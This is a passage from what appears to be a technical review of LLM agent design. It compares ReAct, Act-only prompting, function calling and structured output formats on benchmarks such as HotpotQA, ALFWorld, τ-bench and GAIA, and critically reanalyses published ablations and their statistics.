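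A model may do worse with a calculator that returns only a placeholder than it would under the protocol alone. That would make both the loss from the protocol and the gain from running the tool look too large. Adding the two effects avoids this problem, because the sum compares a working tool with no tool under the same style of prompt. The sum is −32.76 points for Qwen3-4B, −10.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and only −2.80 for Qwen3-32B, so most of Qwen3-32B's loss on GSM8K came from the prompt style.

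Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K results don't support their account of the tax as a problem of noisy questions. For all three models, the gap between chain-of-thought and the tool-using agent was larger on the original questions, which had no distracting sentences, than it was on average. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 17.8 points, compared with 14.12 overall. A simpler reading is that these models could already do primary-school arithmetic and the calculator hindered them. The HotpotQA agents likewise were given the supporting text, whereas Yao and colleagues' agent had to find it. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a tool supplies something the model lacks. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

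Zhang and colleagues propose a gate called G-STEP to recover some of the loss. When the agent tries to finish, a small neural network estimates the probability that the agent should continue. It uses 120 features of the trajectory so far, such as the remaining budget, signs of uncertainty and the wording of the last tool result. If the probability is at least 5%, the program adds a prompt that makes the agent use a tool again before answering. The network's main training examples are problems that the agent failed but chain-of-thought solved. In a second version, the agent also writes a short critique after each calculator result.

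On GSM8K problems kept out of training, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%, and adding the critique raised it to 74.88%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to chain-of-thought. The better of the two versions closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, it raised Qwen3-4B's score by 1.79 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by less than one, and did not improve Qwen3-32B's. The gated agents never outperformed chain-of-thought on GSM8K, so a developer with a similar task would do better to leave out the calculator.

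Even with newer models, whether tools are worth offering depends on the scaffold as well as the task. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, and tested Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6 on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Average accuracy rose in three of the four combinations of model and task in OpenCode, but fell in three of the four in ZeroClaw. With Kimi in OpenCode, correct attempts at 30 mathematics problems rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. The only reliable way to find out whether tools help is to run some tasks with and without them.

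### The dispute over strict formats

Tam and colleagues argued in 2024 that strict formats harm reasoning. They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and varied how strongly they enforced the format. In the mildest version, the model answered freely and then converted its answer in a second step. In a stricter version, the prompt specified the format. The strictest version used an API setting called JSON mode, which they treated as a form of constrained decoding, where the program blocks every token that would break the format.

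Reasoning scores generally fell as the restrictions got tighter, while some classification scores rose. One cause of the drop was the order of the output fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put "answer" before "reason", so it committed to an answer before doing any reasoning. Tam and colleagues ruled out parsing errors as the main cause because some models lost accuracy while producing almost none, but that doesn't hold for every result. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell to 23% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema, and about 60% of its JSON answers on that task had parsing errors.

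Kurt, who works for a company that sells software for constrained decoding, objected that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or describe the fields. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and got slightly higher scores with the constraint than without it: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

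Later, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it through constrained decoding. It tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic in four formats, and found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt only asked for the format. In the other three, it appeared only under constrained decoding. Demonstrations and descriptions of the schema left most of the loss in place. Asking for a format often made models write shorter answers, and they most often lost a correct answer when the length changed a lot.

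There is a mathematical reason why enforcement alone should do little damage. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, with T tokens, and let Z_t be the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step t on the way to Y*. Blocking the other tokens divides the probability of each permitted one by Z_t. If the model gives the right token a probability of 60% and forbidden tokens a total of 20%, the right token's probability rises to 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%. Over the whole answer,

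P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

because no Z_t is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the reasoning before it stays the same. In tests with eleven open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were identical. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from also ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters. The proof offers no protection when the format cuts the reasoning short.

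*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall sharply when the action format leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text. When the API forced it to answer with a function call, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and solved 10%. Models that could write text alongside the call did as well as they did in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88% with the call and 87% in free text, and GPT-4o scored 57% and 56%.

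Recent closed models mostly handle structured output well. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano when they requested a format in the prompt. In one of Fan's JSON tests, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, but the test used a long schema with many fields, and a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off about half of the answers. The score was 84.0% with four times the limit and 90.3% with a schema that had just one field for reasoning. Enforcing an unfamiliar format can still greatly reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues constrained GPT-5.4 nano to XML, its mathematics score dropped by 59 points, whereas constraining it to JSON did no harm. They suspect that its training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

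So strict syntax does little harm once the reasoning is done, but it can do a lot if it replaces or restricts the reasoning. Separating reasoning from formatting works well. When Lee and colleagues let open-weight models answer freely and then reformatted the answers in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cost of a second call by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then enforcing the format. A ReAct step already follows this order, with a free thought before a strict action. However, most of these experiments measured final answers to set questions, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where correct formatting is part of the task.

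### A decision rule

Before choosing a format, run a sample of tasks without tools. If the model does as well that way, leave the tools out. Otherwise:

- Use function calling if the model has training in it and a typical task needs only a few calls. It is also the easiest format to check when a program or a person must approve each action. Let the model write text before the call, and don't force a call on hard problems unless the model reasons separately first. Keep the schema short, and add a demonstration only if the model misuses an argument.
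- Use code if tasks involve loops, a dozen or more dependent calls, or large results that the agent has to filter. The model must be good at programming, and there must be a sandbox. If early results could change the plan, ask for short scripts.
- Use free text if the model has no reliable function calling, or if the environment already takes typed commands. Include demonstrations that match the real tasks in names, argument order and length. If near misses remain, loosen the parser or constrain the action line, but leave the thought free.

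## Deciding whether to ask for written reasoning

Written thoughts take time and tokens, so they are worth asking for only if they raise the success rate. In 2022 experiments by Yao and colleagues, they raised it by about two percentage points when the agent answered questions from Wikipedia, ten in online shopping and more than twenty in household tasks. Later results are less consistent, especially for models that can already call tools.

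### Questions and fact-checking

Yao and colleagues made their other question-answering prompts by removing parts of the ReAct demonstrations. Besides the Act-only prompt, these were a chain-of-thought prompt without the actions and observations, and a standard prompt with only questions and answers. The table gives their results with PaLM-540B. HotpotQA answers are scored by exact match, the percentage that match the reference text.

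| Method | FEVER, accuracy | HotpotQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.1 | 28.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| Act-only | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| ReAct | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Self-consistency | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 64.6 | 34.2 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 62.0 | 35.1 |
| Best trained systems of the time | 89.5 | 67.5 |

ReAct beat Act-only prompting by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. In a separate test on 500 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions, ReAct with the same model scored 29.4, so using different questions can change the score by as much as removing the thoughts did. ReAct's lead on both datasets makes pure chance less likely, but the gains are small.

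On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than chain-of-thought and even the standard prompt, which involves neither reasoning nor searching. PaLM evidently knew many of the answers already, and the search tool was weak. Searching helped more on FEVER, where even the Act-only agent beat chain-of-thought. Yao and colleagues point out that true and false claims may differ only in a small detail, so the model needs the exact fact.

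Exact-match scoring can also penalize an agent for giving an up-to-date answer. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel that had expanded since the dataset came out. Only the ReAct agent found the new figure, which didn't match the outdated reference answer.

The best results came from combining ReAct with self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. When ReAct runs first, the program switches to self-consistency at the step limit. This limit rules out few correct answers, since only 0.84% of the trajectories that ended correctly on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used every step. When self-consistency runs first, the program switches to ReAct if the most common answer appears in fewer than half of the samples, which means ten or fewer of 21.

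Running ReAct first worked better on HotpotQA, while running self-consistency first worked better on FEVER. Both combinations needed only three to five samples to match self-consistency alone with 21. Neither trigger for switching methods requires knowing the right answer, so developers can use them in a working system. Sampling first makes sense when the model can answer most questions unaided, because the agent then searches only when the samples disagree.

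### Household tasks and shopping

Thoughts made a much larger difference in ALFWorld. The table shows the percentage of test games that each kind of agent completed. The last two columns are for the goal-restating variant modelled on *Inner Monologue*.

| Task | Act-only, best | ReAct, average | ReAct, best | Goal-restating, average | Goal-restating, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 88 | 65 | 92 | 55 | 62 |
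| Clean | 42 | 39 | 58 | 59 | 68 |
| Heat | 74 | 83 | 96 | 60 | 87 |
| Cool | 67 | 76 | 86 | 55 | 57 |
| Examine under a lamp | 72 | 55 | 78 | 23 | 39 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 41 | 24 | 41 | 24 | 33 |
| All games | 45 | 57 | 71 | 48 | 53 |

"Best" and "average" refer to six versions of the prompt. Even the worst ReAct version completed 48% of the games, more than the best Act-only version. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type, completed 37%. Across the six matched pairs of prompts, ReAct's relative improvement in success rate over Act-only ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%, which implies an Act-only average of roughly 35%. Without thoughts, the agents often failed to break the goal into stages or lost track of what they had already done.

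ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across six prompts, so Yao and colleagues' claim that it is robust to the choice of prompt is true only of its lead over Act-only prompting. The six prompts hardly differ: they use the three possible pairs of the same three trajectories per task type, each in two orders. Chance explains some of the range, since six equally good prompts could easily end up ten points apart on 134 games. Even so, the choice and order of two demonstrations seem to have mattered almost as much as the thoughts did. The 71% is also inflated because Yao and colleagues identified the best prompt by its score on the test games. A developer who writes a single prompt can expect something closer to the average of 57%.

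The six task scores in the Act-only column average 64%, far above the overall 45%. Most likely, each task score comes from the best prompt for that task, while the overall figure comes from the best single set of prompts. ReAct's best task scores average 75%, so if this explanation is right, tuning the prompt for each type of task would shrink ReAct's lead from 26 points to about 11.

With one demonstration, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 WebShop test requests and Act-only prompting on 30.1%. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 human trajectories reached 29.1%, and one also trained with reinforcement learning on 10,587 shopping requests reached 28.7%. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%, partly because they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

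The average WebShop score, which gives partial credit for meeting some requirements, rose only 4.3 points, from 62.3 to 66.6. The larger gain in success rate suggests that the thoughts mainly turned nearly correct purchases into fully correct ones. In one thought, the agent connected a request for a space-saving ottoman bench with the options "39x18x18inch" and "blue".

Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, compared with PaLM's 70.9% on the same prompts, and scored 30.8 on the 500 HotpotQA questions, compared with 29.4. ReAct therefore did not depend on PaLM. But they give no Act-only scores for GPT-3, so these results do not show how much the thoughts contributed.

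### Which thoughts help

The goal-restating variant completed 53% of ALFWorld games with its best prompts, 18 percentage points below ReAct, though the averages differed by only nine points. Both agents received the same kind of feedback from the game, but the variant's thoughts were reminders, such as "First I need to find a lettuce", which occurs four times in one demonstration. The experiment is therefore better read as a comparison between plain reminders and the more varied thoughts in ReAct's demonstrations. Yao and colleagues instead present it as a comparison between internal reasoning and reacting to external feedback.

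Even plain reminders seem to help, since the variant's best result was eight points above Act-only's. On cleaning tasks it also beat ReAct, by 20 points on average. This is surprising because the variant never planned to clean the knife in the game described earlier, and it shows that a single printed trajectory can be misleading. Perhaps an agent that keeps repeating that it has to clean an object is less likely to skip that step.

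Demonstrations should include thoughts that serve a specific purpose, such as noting that a stage is complete. Ablations from 2025 examine whether the agent benefits from its own reasoning or from the hints in the demonstrations.

### Small models

Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with any of the other three basic prompts. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of teaching these models both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

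Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models on 3,000 ReAct-generated trajectories that ended in a correct answer, training them to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations. They did the same for the other three methods. Fine-tuning reversed the ranking, making ReAct the best of the four. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat all four methods prompted on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat all four prompted on PaLM-540B.

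Fine-tuning on standard or chain-of-thought answers worked much less well, and performance soon began to fall as training continued. Yao and colleagues argue that such training makes a model memorize facts, some possibly invented, whereas ReAct and Act-only trajectories teach it to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions.

A weak model may do poorly with a ReAct prompt even on a task where reasoning can help. If fine-tuning is possible, a stronger model can supply the training trajectories. If not, Act-only prompting and answering without tools are both worth testing.

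### Models that already call tools

By 2024, many models were trained in function calling, so developers had to choose between that and a ReAct prompt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in customer service. Yao also led the work on ReAct. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

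The text-based agents had instructions but no demonstrations. The ReAct agent wrote a thought and then an action in JSON, while the Act-only agent wrote just the action. In retail, function calling consistently beat both text formats on the strongest models, and ReAct consistently beat Act-only. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks with function calling. Yao, Shinn and colleagues also gave function-calling agents a "think" tool, which let them write down reasoning without changing the format of the other actions. The tool did not improve results, perhaps because most of the models had not been trained to reason this way.

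Other results for GPT-4o don't confirm that thoughts help in the text formats. Sierra's *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark's code repository, includes airline results by method. The table shows the percentage chance that the agent succeeds in all of a given number of attempts at the same task.

| Method | One attempt | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 42.0 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
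| Act-only | 36.5 | 21.7 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| ReAct | 32.5 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 16.0 |

The ReAct agent succeeded less often than the Act-only agent on a single attempt but was slightly more consistent over several attempts. Neither difference is strong evidence, because four percentage points is only two of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of those tasks also have known faults, such as wrong answer keys.

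For retail, Wizwand's *Tool-use performance on Tau-bench Retail (test)*, a collection of benchmark results, lists scores from September 2024 of 65.2% for function calling, 63.1% for Act-only and 54.4% for ReAct. Act-only scored higher than ReAct here, the reverse of Yao, Shinn and colleagues' experiment. Function calling comes first in all three comparisons, so a model trained in it should probably use it, but it remains unclear from these results whether GPT-4o gained anything from written thoughts.

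Cost is a weak reason to leave thoughts out of an agent like this. The GPT-4o agent cost $0.38 per retail task, and 95.9% of that was for input, mostly the policy and tool descriptions, which are included again at every step. A short thought adds little output, although it also becomes part of the input for later steps.

τ-bench scores have risen a lot since then. Steel.dev's online tracker, *tau bench*, lists 88.2% for the model Step-3.5-Flash. Developers have also trained newer models to reason between tool calls, so the failure of the "think" tool in 2024 is weak evidence about them.

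### Giving the planning to a separate agent

In a ReAct trajectory, thoughts about the overall plan are mixed with failed commands and long tool outputs. *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2026) separates planning from execution by using a planner and an executor. The planner reasons about the whole task and sends the executor one sub-question at a time. The executor works on it in its own ReAct loop and returns only the result. The planner then continues or revises the plan. When a database query or table returns more than 100 tokens, the executor sees the first 100, and the program stores the full output in a variable that the executor can analyse with Python.

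Molinari and Ciravegna tested this design, RP-ReAct, on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require databases, documents and other tools. The prompts contained worked examples for only some of the subject areas. The table gives mean accuracy (%) across four open-weight reasoning models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. An asterisk marks question sets that had examples in the prompt.

| Subject | Easy: ReAct | Easy: RP-ReAct | Hard: ReAct | Hard: RP-ReAct |
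|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 63 | 52 | 40* | 25* |
| SciREX | 9* | 7* | 13 | 19 |
| Flight | 47* | 34* | 13* | 10* |
| Airbnb | 61 | 69 | 22 | 26 |
| Coffee | 55* | 66* | 8 | 27 |

On the hard questions, ReAct did better in the two subjects that had examples, and RP-ReAct did better in the three that had none. Molinari and Ciravegna attribute this to the kind of examples each method uses. A ReAct example shows a complete solution to one kind of question, so it is less useful for other kinds. The examples for RP-ReAct's executor show single operations, such as filtering a database, which it can reuse in any subject.

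The pattern is weaker on the easy questions. ReAct led in three of the five subjects, including Yelp, which had no examples, but RP-ReAct led in Coffee, which had examples. The planner sometimes hindered simple tasks by loading the same database twice or checking results unnecessarily.

Averaged over the five subjects, ReAct and RP-ReAct perform almost equally. ReAct scores 47% on easy questions and 19% on hard ones, while RP-ReAct scores 46% and 21%. RP-ReAct's advantage on hard questions comes mostly from Coffee, and its loss on Yelp cancels much of that gain.

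RP-ReAct could take up to 100 steps and ReAct only 20, so Molinari and Ciravegna tested whether the higher limit explained RP-ReAct's successes. Using the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b, they gave ReAct 100 steps on the questions that RP-ReAct had solved but on which ReAct had run out of steps. ReAct's performance rose by an average of only 4.8%, because it usually kept following a wrong path or ran out of steps again. But the comparison doesn't separate the planner's effect from that of storing long outputs. A developer whose agent struggles with large tables could try the storage first, since it requires no second agent.

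Neither design worked reliably with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which scored no higher than 11% on hard questions. Dividing the work therefore still requires a capable model.

### Checking actions and answers separately

A ReAct agent also decides for itself whether an action is sensible and whether the task is complete. If it has written a false thought, it may rely on that thought in both decisions. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual thoughts and actions but hands these two decisions to separate model calls. A Critic can block an action before the program executes it, for example if it breaks a task rule. After each action, a Context Manager rewrites a short summary of what the environment has confirmed, leaving out the agent's unverified reasoning. The run ends successfully only if this summary supports the claim that the task is complete.

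Vohra and colleagues compared DeReAct with ReAct on 165 GAIA questions, which require research and tools, and 489 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the mean success rate of a single attempt, in per cent.

| Main model | GAIA: ReAct | GAIA: DeReAct | SWE-bench: ReAct | SWE-bench: DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
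| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

The gains shrank as the main model got stronger. Both of Qwen's gains and Sonnet's gain on SWE-bench were statistically significant, but Sonnet's gain on GAIA and the small changes with Opus could have been due to chance. Part of Qwen's improvement may have come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which acted as its Critic and Context Manager.

Each check helped most on a different benchmark. For Qwen on SWE-bench, the Critic alone added 6.6 points, while the Context Manager alone lowered the score by 3.5. On GAIA, the Critic alone added 0.7 points and the Context Manager alone added 4.9. A check can also lower performance if the model running it is too weak. With Opus as the main model on GAIA, the success rate fell by 5.0 points when Haiku managed the context, but rose by 1.0 when Opus managed it with the other settings unchanged.

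Opus gave better-supported answers when asked for written reasoning, but about the same number were correct. In a separate model's ratings of the GAIA trajectories, the share with complete evidence rose from 61.3% to 69.7%, and the share in which the agent admitted to guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%. The extra checks could be worthwhile when someone will act on the answer without verifying it.

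If the aim is only to complete more tasks, a stronger model is a better use of money than DeReAct. On GAIA, the median run with Qwen cost $0.01 with ReAct and $0.35 with DeReAct. Sonnet with plain ReAct cost $0.13 and succeeded more often than Qwen with DeReAct. Opus with plain ReAct cost $0.21 and succeeded more often than Sonnet with DeReAct, which cost $0.43. These are list prices without discounts for repeated input. Such discounts would favour ReAct further because it resends its whole history at each step.

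## Testing whether the reasoning or the demonstrations produce the score

ReAct and Act-only prompts contain the same demonstrated actions, so comparing them cannot show how much those actions contribute to the score. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed the thoughts and the demonstrated tasks one at a time. They concluded that the thoughts contribute little and that ReAct works because its demonstrations closely resemble the new task. Their results support the claim about resemblance much better than the claim about thoughts.

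### Twelve changes to one prompt

Bhambri and colleagues used the ALFWorld prompts and code from Yao and colleagues and changed only the demonstrations. Each prompt normally has two demonstrations, both of the same task type as the game being played. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 test games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus cost more to run, so they played only 60, ten of each task type.

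The examples in the table come from a demonstration in which the agent finds an apple in a garbage can and puts it on a side table.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan first | One opening thought covers the whole task: "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it" |
| Plan first, no names | The same, but with "the object" for the apple and "the desired location" for the table |
| Placebo | Every thought becomes "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" |
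| Reversed sentences | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3)" |
| Failures | The agent tries to put the apple down before picking it up, and nothing happens |
| Explained failures | The agent adds "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3" |
| Synonyms | The fridge becomes a refrigerator and the side table a nightstand |
| Repeats | The agent goes back to tables it has already searched |
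| Shortest route | The agent goes straight to the garbage can |
| One mismatch | One of the two demonstrations is about examining an object under a lamp |
| Two mismatches | Both demonstrations are about examining an object under a lamp |
| All six types | The prompt has one demonstration of each task type, with the matching one last |

Most of the ALFWorld results had appeared a year earlier in a preprint by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, which had no Act-only baseline. GPT-3.5-Instruct's score with ordinary ReAct rose from 44.7% in the preprint to 50.7% in the journal version, while its placebo score stayed at 41%, so the loss from replacing real thoughts with a placebo grew from about four points to about ten.

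### Changing the thoughts

The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Plan first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Plan first, no names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reversed sentences | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
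| Failures | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

Moving the reasoning to the start helped all three OpenAI models, and Claude lost only four games out of 60. Bhambri and colleagues say this refutes the idea that reasoning has to alternate with actions. That seems right for ALFWorld. Nothing in the rooms changes unless the agent changes it, and every game of a given type follows the same stages, so an agent can plan most of the task before it starts.

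A plan is still reasoning, however, and the model writes a new one for each game. Compared with Act-only prompting, planning before acting raised the score by 12 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 18 for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 7 for Claude, and lowered it only for GPT-4. This suggests that written reasoning helped most of the models, even though the position Yao and colleagues chose for it was often not the best.

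One printed game, in which the agent has to put a pencil on a shelf, shows how later thoughts can do harm. The ReAct agent finds the pencil and reaches the first shelf, but notes that the shelf is empty and concludes that it needs a different one. It rejects the second shelf because there is a mug on it. After several more thoughts like these, it decides that the pencil can't go anywhere in the room and fails. The agent succeeds when it writes a single plan at the start and no further thoughts.

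The placebo results differ by model. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about the same with real thoughts, empty ones or none, as it should if the content of thoughts doesn't matter. Claude's score fell from 56.6% to 30% with the placebo, but this drop has two possible sources, which the Act-only score helps to separate:

ReAct − placebo = (ReAct − Act-only) + (Act-only − placebo)

Half of Claude's 26.6-point loss came from removing useful thoughts, and the other half came from adding useless ones. A placebo in a prompt is therefore not neutral, perhaps because the agent uses turns on it or because it interrupts the sequence of actions. Without an Act-only baseline, the whole loss would seem to come from removing real reasoning.

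The printed prompt with failures contains no thoughts. It is an Act-only prompt with two mistakes added, so its results belong with the Act-only results. Bhambri and colleagues instead describe it as weaker guidance and count its good results as evidence that the content of the reasoning is unimportant.

In this grouping, GPT-4 scored 70% and 60% with the two prompts that had no thoughts, and between 26.6% and 40% with the six that had them. Thoughts did not always go with a low score, however, since GPT-4 reached 53.3% when the demonstrations kept their thoughts but took the shortest route to the goal. The cause of the pattern is unclear. Each thought takes up a turn in this scaffold, so an agent that thinks too often may run out of turns, but Bhambri and colleagues don't report how many thoughts GPT-4 wrote or how its games ended.

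"On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models" reports that thoughts were followed by an invalid action 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. The paper concludes that the models cannot put their own thoughts into practice. Supporting that conclusion would also require the rate of invalid actions after other actions. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed only about a quarter of its games with ReAct, so its error rate may have been high throughout.

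### Changing the demonstrations

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Repeats | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One mismatch | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Two mismatches | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| All six types | 32.0 | Too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |

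With two mismatched demonstrations, every model's score fell sharply, and an older version of GPT-4 scored zero. No change to the thoughts had an effect this large and this consistent, which is the best evidence for Bhambri and colleagues' main claim. They interpret the result as approximate retrieval, meaning that the model finds a similar solution in its prompt and copies it with small changes.

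Part of the collapse has a simpler explanation. The OpenAI models' prompt does not list the available commands, so a model can learn them only from the demonstrations. In the mismatched prompts, heating tasks came with demonstrations of putting one object somewhere, which never use `heat`, and cooling tasks with demonstrations of putting two objects somewhere, which never use `cool`. Judging by what the tasks involve, the demonstrations lacked a necessary command for five of the six types. A model might guess `clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1` after seeing `cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1`, but demonstrations of only putting objects somewhere give no such hint, and a person with the same two examples and no list of commands might fail too.

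Two smaller experiments with GPT-3.5-Instruct avoid this problem. In one, the demonstrations show how to put one object somewhere, and the new task is to put two there. This requires no new commands, only repeating the same steps, yet success fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the demonstrations show how to heat an object and put it somewhere, and the new task is only to put an object somewhere. Success fell from 18% to zero, although the demonstrations contained every command the agent needed.

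These are better tests of whether a model can adapt an example, and their results support Bhambri and colleagues. But the tests are small. ALFWorld's standard test set has only 17 games with two objects, so a fall from 52% to 9% would mean going from about nine successes to one or two. Both experiments also used a single model, which had already proved sensitive to mismatches.

With a single mismatched demonstration, GPT-3.5-Instruct lost almost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude lost none. Apparently only some models can find the relevant example and ignore the other. When a prompt included one demonstration of every task type, the models that could fit it into their context performed about as well as with two matching demonstrations. Developers who don't know which type of task will come next can therefore include one of each, provided there are few types and the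 context is long enough.

The printed prompt for the synonym test is faulty, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop from 27.6% to 1.6% may not be evidence of brittleness. An automatic replacement seems to have turned every "pen" into "ballpointpen", including the one in "open", and potatoes into "saucepanatos". In the demonstration, the agent types `oballpointpen refrigerator 1`, and the game responds as if the refrigerator had opened. If the experiments used this text, an agent that copied the command could never open a closed container. Copying "refrigerator" would also fail, because the new games kept the original object names.

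Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only a few points with this prompt, so they must have disregarded most of the errors. For the other models, the result is consistent with heavy copying, but it doesn't show that an ordinary change of vocabulary would make their scores collapse.

Demonstrations that showed only the shortest route lowered the scores of three models and doubled GPT-4's. The losses are understandable because these demonstrations leave out the search, which is most of what an ALFWorld agent does. GPT-4's gain is harder to explain. GPT-4 may have copied the long searches in the ordinary demonstrations too closely, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

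Bhambri and colleagues also changed the thoughts and the demonstrations together, though only for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the plan at the start, the model's score fell from 46.6% to 28.3% with one mismatch and to 10.4% with two. That is a severe loss, but still well above the 1.6% it scored with ordinary ReAct and two mismatches. The form of the reasoning seems to have made some difference even when the demonstrations were a poor fit.

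### How much could be chance

The journal version gives 95% confidence intervals for the altered prompts. For a success rate p measured on n games, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The older GPT-4 scored 43.3% with the plan first, and its printed interval is 33.6% to 53.0% (±9.7 points). That width fits 100 games, but the model played 60, so the interval should be 30.8% to 55.8% (±12.5 points). The printed intervals for the models that played 134 games also fit 100 games, so they are slightly too wide.

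Comparing two prompts requires an interval for the difference, which combines the uncertainty of both scores:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

The table applies this formula to the main comparisons, using the actual number of games.

| Change | Model | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only to ReAct | GPT-4-0613 | −43.3 | −59 to −27 |
| ReAct to plan first | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +19.0 | +8 to +30 |
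| ReAct to plan first | Claude 3 Opus | −6.6 | −24 to +11 |
| ReAct to placebo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.4 | −8 to +13 |
| ReAct to placebo | Claude 3 Opus | −26.6 | −44 to −10 |
| ReAct to one mismatch | GPT-3.5-Instruct | −32.8 | −43 to −22 |
| ReAct to two mismatches | Claude 3 Opus | −50.0 | −64 to −36 |

The collapse with two mismatches is far too large to be due to chance. So is Act-only prompting's lead over ReAct on GPT-4, but on the other three models the gap between the two methods could be due to chance, whichever scored higher. Claude's lower score with the placebo probably reflects a real effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's placebo result is consistent with real thoughts raising the score by eight points or lowering it by 13, so it doesn't show that their content makes no difference.

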